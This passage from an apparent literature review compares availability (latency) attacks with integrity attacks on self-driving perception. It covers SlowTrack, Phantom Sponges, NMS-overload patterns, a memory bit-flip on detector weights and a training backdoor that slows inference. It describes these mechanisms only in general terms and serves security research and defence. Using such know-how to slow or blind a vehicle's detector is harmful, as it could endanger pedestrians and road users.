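Later reviews include a few availability attacks, but their categories make such attacks hard to see. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and sorted the attackers' goals into object misclassification, misdetection and tracking errors, and lane misdetection, with no category for delay. In a separate classification, they label three of the studies as denial of service: Ma and colleagues' attack on tracking, Liu and colleagues' attack on LiDAR processing time, and an attack that disrupts LiDAR with electromagnetic interference. They record the goals of all three as hiding objects, creating them or causing other errors. For the attack on tracking, this describes the false boxes but omits the delay they were meant to cause.

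Their search may have missed others. The keywords they list include "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing" and "sensor security", but none concern latency or denial of service, and Phantom Sponges is not among the 48. They also don't include availability among the research gaps they identify, which concern sensor fusion, gradual degradation and testing in real conditions.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 and selected 21 attacks. Only one of these, SlowTrack, works by delay. Their definition of a model-level failure includes increased latency, but they have no category for it among model-level results, which they divide into wrong steering angles, misdetected objects, misclassifications and wrong decisions. They discuss SlowTrack among the misdetections.

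Their selection rules also lower the count of availability attacks. They required evidence of a vehicle failure, which excludes latency attacks that researchers had tested only on a detector. They also discarded attacks that make a sensor malfunction without involving a neural network, which excludes most blinding and jamming. But at least three of the remaining 20 attacks can make a vehicle freeze or stop completely, so counting availability attacks by lost service would again give a higher number.

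Gupta and Passerone consider confidentiality, integrity and availability, and point out that two earlier surveys with substantial coverage of machine learning security had not examined how attacks affect these properties. But none of the eight kinds of attack in their own analysis is defined by delay.

| Review | Period covered | Attacks or studies | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Mainly 2017–2021 | 54 entries | 0, or 4 (7.4%) if immobilised cars count |
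| Khan and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 48 studies | 3 classed as denial of service (6.3%) |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | January 2017–January 2024 | 21 papers | 1 latency attack (4.8%) |

These percentages measure different things, though they look similar. The 4.8% counts only latency attacks, and the 2022 figure of 7.4% includes none. The second and third rows also overlap, since SlowTrack is one of the three studies in the second and the only one in the third.

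The following list is a selection of work on delaying perception, or on delaying models that could perform it, ordered by year of first publication.

| Year | Attacks | Defences, re-tests and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Phantom Sponges | – |
| 2023 | Overload, SlowTrack, SlowLiDAR | – |
| 2024 | SlowPerception | *Can't Slow me Down* |
| 2025 | DetStorm, CP-FREEZER | *Latency NMS Attacks* |
| 2026 | *TrackFlood*, VIDDoS, ChronoPatch, *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks* | *TrackShield*, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* |

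The table omits *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) because its attacks stop the car through the planner while perception works normally. Some of the listed attacks are only loosely connected to driving. Chen and colleagues tested Overload on general photographs, and the last row's attack on reasoning concerns robots. The literature is also concentrated in a few groups. Ma and colleagues wrote two of the 11 attack papers, and Gu wrote *TrackFlood*, *TrackShield* and the survey with different co-authors.

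In that survey, Gu and colleagues describe at least five more attacks on detectors, including *Beyond PhantomSponges*, which increased the running time of NMS by up to 550%, and a backdoor, planted during training, that makes inputs with a particular trigger take longer to process. That brings the total to 16. Even if nobody had published an integrity attack after 2021, these 16 would make up only 23% of the combined total of 70. The real share must be much lower, because researchers have kept publishing integrity attacks, including those in most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed.

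The premise about published attacks therefore still holds in 2026, in a weaker form. Availability now has its own attacks, defences and survey, but this work remains a small minority of research on driving perception.

### Is late perception as dangerous as wrong perception?

Shen and colleagues call availability and confidentiality "equally important from the general security field perspective". That is a reason to study them, but it does not show that they matter equally in a car. A day without service can be a serious loss for a bank even if nobody is hurt. In a car, the relative importance of availability depends on what happens in the seconds after perception fails.

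Availability attacks could do about as much harm as integrity attacks, because a pedestrian detected too late for the car to brake is no safer than one the detector misses. In the SlowTrack and SlowPerception simulations, delays of about a second led to collisions even though the researchers had added no false objects.

The main reply is that a timer can detect late perception. If no object list arrives by the deadline, the software can stop the car, whatever the cause. An integrity failure gives no such warning, because a list with a missing pedestrian arrives on time and looks like any other list. This is a good reason to consider integrity attacks more dangerous in general, and it would partly justify the imbalance in research. SlowTrack's simulated crashes do not refute it, because they show what delay did to one driving system, not what it would do to a car with a well-designed fallback.

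But a car keeps moving for some time after its software commands a stop. The simulated car in Shen and colleagues' stop-sign tests braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, which gives the following stopping time and distance.

| Speed | Time to stop | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.5 s | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.1 s | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.2 s | 113 m |

If the attack continues, the car has no up-to-date object list throughout that time. By the time the car stopped from 50 kilometres per hour, its last list would be more than four seconds old, long enough for someone to step off the pavement into its path. Braking harder would shorten the stop but increase the risk of a rear-end collision. A safe stop therefore needs a second source of perception that the attack does not slow, such as a simple radar or LiDAR check for anything directly ahead. This second source must run on separate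 hardware or at least have reserved processing time.

The deadline itself is another weakness. Gu and colleagues point out that the standard levels of driving automation do not define a single deadline for perception. The acceptable delay depends on speed, the sensors' frame rate, braking distance, the design of the system and how it controls the car. During a 200-millisecond delay, a car travels 1.4 metres at 25 kilometres per hour and 6.1 metres at 110. If engineers choose a limit that suits city streets, an attacker could cause a dangerous delay on a fast road without triggering the timer. If they choose a strict limit for all roads, the car will sometimes stop for harmless delays. A limit that varies with speed would reduce both problems.

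### When stopping is the hazard

The reply also depends on a stationary car being safe. A stopped car is often safe in a quiet street, but not on a level crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway, just beyond a blind bend or across the only route out of a fire station.

Suppose an attack makes a car stop in its lane, with its timer and fallback both working as intended, 80 metres beyond the point where following drivers can first see it. A driver arriving at 100 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 55 metres. The driver needs 97 metres to stop and has only 80, so the vehicle hits the stopped car.

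The car could avoid this by pulling off the road before it stops. That is safer than stopping in the lane, but it requires more perception, which the attacker has disrupted. The car has to find a gap in the next lane, locate the edge of the road and make sure that nobody is standing there. An independent backup system could do this during an attack, but then the safety argument depends on how good the backup is, not on the car's ability to notice a late result.

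The answer is different for cars that share the driving with a person. With a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, the driver is already watching the road and can take over at once, at least in principle. If the car lets the driver look away until it signals for a takeover, the driver needs time to regain control. Tang and colleagues assumed 2.72 seconds in their study of delayed takeover warnings, and at 100 kilometres per hour the car covers about 76 metres in that time. In a robotaxi, nobody can take over immediately.

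An availability attack can therefore cause comparable harm, but more has to go wrong than in an undetected integrity failure. The attack must last longer than the car can tolerate old information, and the car must either lack an independent way to see while it stops or stop somewhere dangerous. Nobody has published how often those conditions occur on real routes. Without that data, there is no basis for saying that availability and integrity deserve equal attention, or that 5% is the wrong share for availability.

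### Whether attackers can do it, and why they would bother

The evidence that attackers can delay perception is strongest for software in a laboratory. Gu and colleagues summarise 13 attacks on perception that they call representative. Eight change the input digitally, two use a projector, one sends false messages between vehicles, one poisons the training data and one tampers with hardware. Only two have results from a closed-loop driving simulation. Gu and colleagues state that none of the 13 amounts to a full deployment on the road.

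The attacker also usually needs detailed knowledge of the target. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Gu and colleagues relax that requirement by collecting reusable pieces of adversarial patterns and assembling them later. Their method made several common detectors and Google's commercial image-recognition service detect phantom objects, for less than a dollar per example. This makes phantoms cheaper to create without inside knowledge, but the study did not measure delays in a driving system.

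Other attacks bypass the camera. One flipped 31 bits in a detector's stored parameters by disturbing the computer's memory, which raised latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4 times. An attacker with that kind of access to a car's computer could do many other things, so the result is better evidence that the detector's timing is fragile than that this attack is a likely threat.

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that an adversarial pattern is an expensive way to immobilise a car when a traffic cone costs a few dollars. In San Francisco in 2023, people stopped robotaxis by placing cones on them, without gradients, a projector or any knowledge of the software. Wan and colleagues' roadside cardboard boxes are almost as simple, and anyone can block a lane by parking in it.

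The objection holds for attacks that immobilise a car. If someone puts a cone on a car and its sensors report an obstacle, the perception system has produced the correct output on time, so better defences for detectors and trackers would not help.

The cone is a weaker objection to latency research as a whole. Someone placing a cone has to reach the car, so in practice the car is stationary or moving slowly, and everyone can see what has happened. A latency attack is meant to work on a moving car that keeps driving on old information. The danger is a late reaction at speed, which a cone on the bonnet does not cause. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report what an attack costs the attacker, but argue that cost alone should not decide whether a safety threat matters, since someone who wants to cause a crash may be willing to spend a lot to delay a single manoeuvre.

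The objection applies equally to integrity. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or take it down, which defeats every detector and human drivers too. If simple alternatives made adversarial research pointless, the 52 integrity attacks in the 2022 table would be as pointless as SlowTrack. Such alternatives therefore cannot explain why researchers chose integrity over availability.

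In another example, a power outage in San Francisco left robotaxis stalled in December 2025. The outage is relevant to the question of harm because a single cause affected many vehicles at once, whereas each cone stops one car. It was an accident, so it is not evidence that anyone can attack perception, and it does not show that a detector was late or wrong. An attack could also affect many vehicles if it used a universal pattern beside a busy road and many of the passing cars ran the same detector. Each car might respond safely by stopping, but together they could still block the road for ambulances and fire engines. Researchers have tested latency attacks on one vehicle at a time, so this scenario remains hypothetical.

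### Why integrity came first

Researchers have documented some of the reasons for the imbalance. Shen and colleagues linked availability to the communication channels between components, and suggested that availability attacks might become feasible once researchers explored software and network attacks more thoroughly. Only 6 of their 54 entries used that route. In the drone literature, the share was 53.8%, and many of those attacks exploited radio links, such as the one to the ground station. Disrupting a radio link is an obvious way to deny service to a drone that depends on it, while a car that drives with its own sensors gives attackers fewer such options. This plausibly explains the contrast with drones, but it is now partly out of date, because most latency attacks on perception since 2022 have worked through the image rather than a network.

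Earlier research on adversarial examples has also influenced this work. Half of the attacks in the 2022 table changed an object's texture, for instance with a sticker or poster. Shen and colleagues thought this was probably because such attacks are direct physical versions of the pixel changes that researchers had already studied. Gu and colleagues observe that most work on adversarial examples aims to cause misclassification.

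Image classification may have steered researchers away from timing. This is a plausible conjecture because an ordinary image classifier performs nearly the same computation for every image and has no NMS or tracker to overload, so researchers who began with classifiers had little delay to discover. Results with sponge examples fit this account. Gu and colleagues report that sponge examples raised the response time of an online translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds but had less effect on image models. A later study found an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results. These findings don't prove why researchers chose their topics.

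Researchers may also have favored integrity attacks because the results are easier to demonstrate and compare. A team can show that a detector labels a stop sign as a person by displaying its output, and another team with the same model and image should get the same result. A delay has no such natural threshold for success. Gu and colleagues found that researchers report slowdowns as multiples, milliseconds, operations, energy, frame rates or crash rates, which makes their results hard to compare. Whether this difficulty has affected researchers' choice of topic is not well documented.

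Timing also depends on the computer. *Latency NMS Attacks* re-tested NMS attacks by measuring how long NMS took with different numbers of boxes on seven hardware platforms, and calculated what an attack could achieve. It concluded that when NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough boxes to make it exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on the main processor, an attack could cause a delay of two seconds on YOLOv5 but less than half a second on YOLOv8, because candidates are capped at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8.

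A reported two-second delay may therefore come from an old detector running NMS on the wrong processor. Gu and colleagues add that the original papers did not state the settings that matter most, including the image resolution, the confidence threshold and the cap. Such results are difficult to reproduce and easy to dismiss, which could discourage people from entering the field. It could also attract people, since a large slowdown multiple measured on slow software makes an impressive headline.

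Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of attacks on sensor fusion partly to divided expertise, because few groups know signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering equally well. This may also help explain the gap in availability research. A convincing latency study requires designing the adversarial pattern, measuring execution times on the kind of computer a car would use, and knowing how late the planner can receive its object list before the car is in danger.
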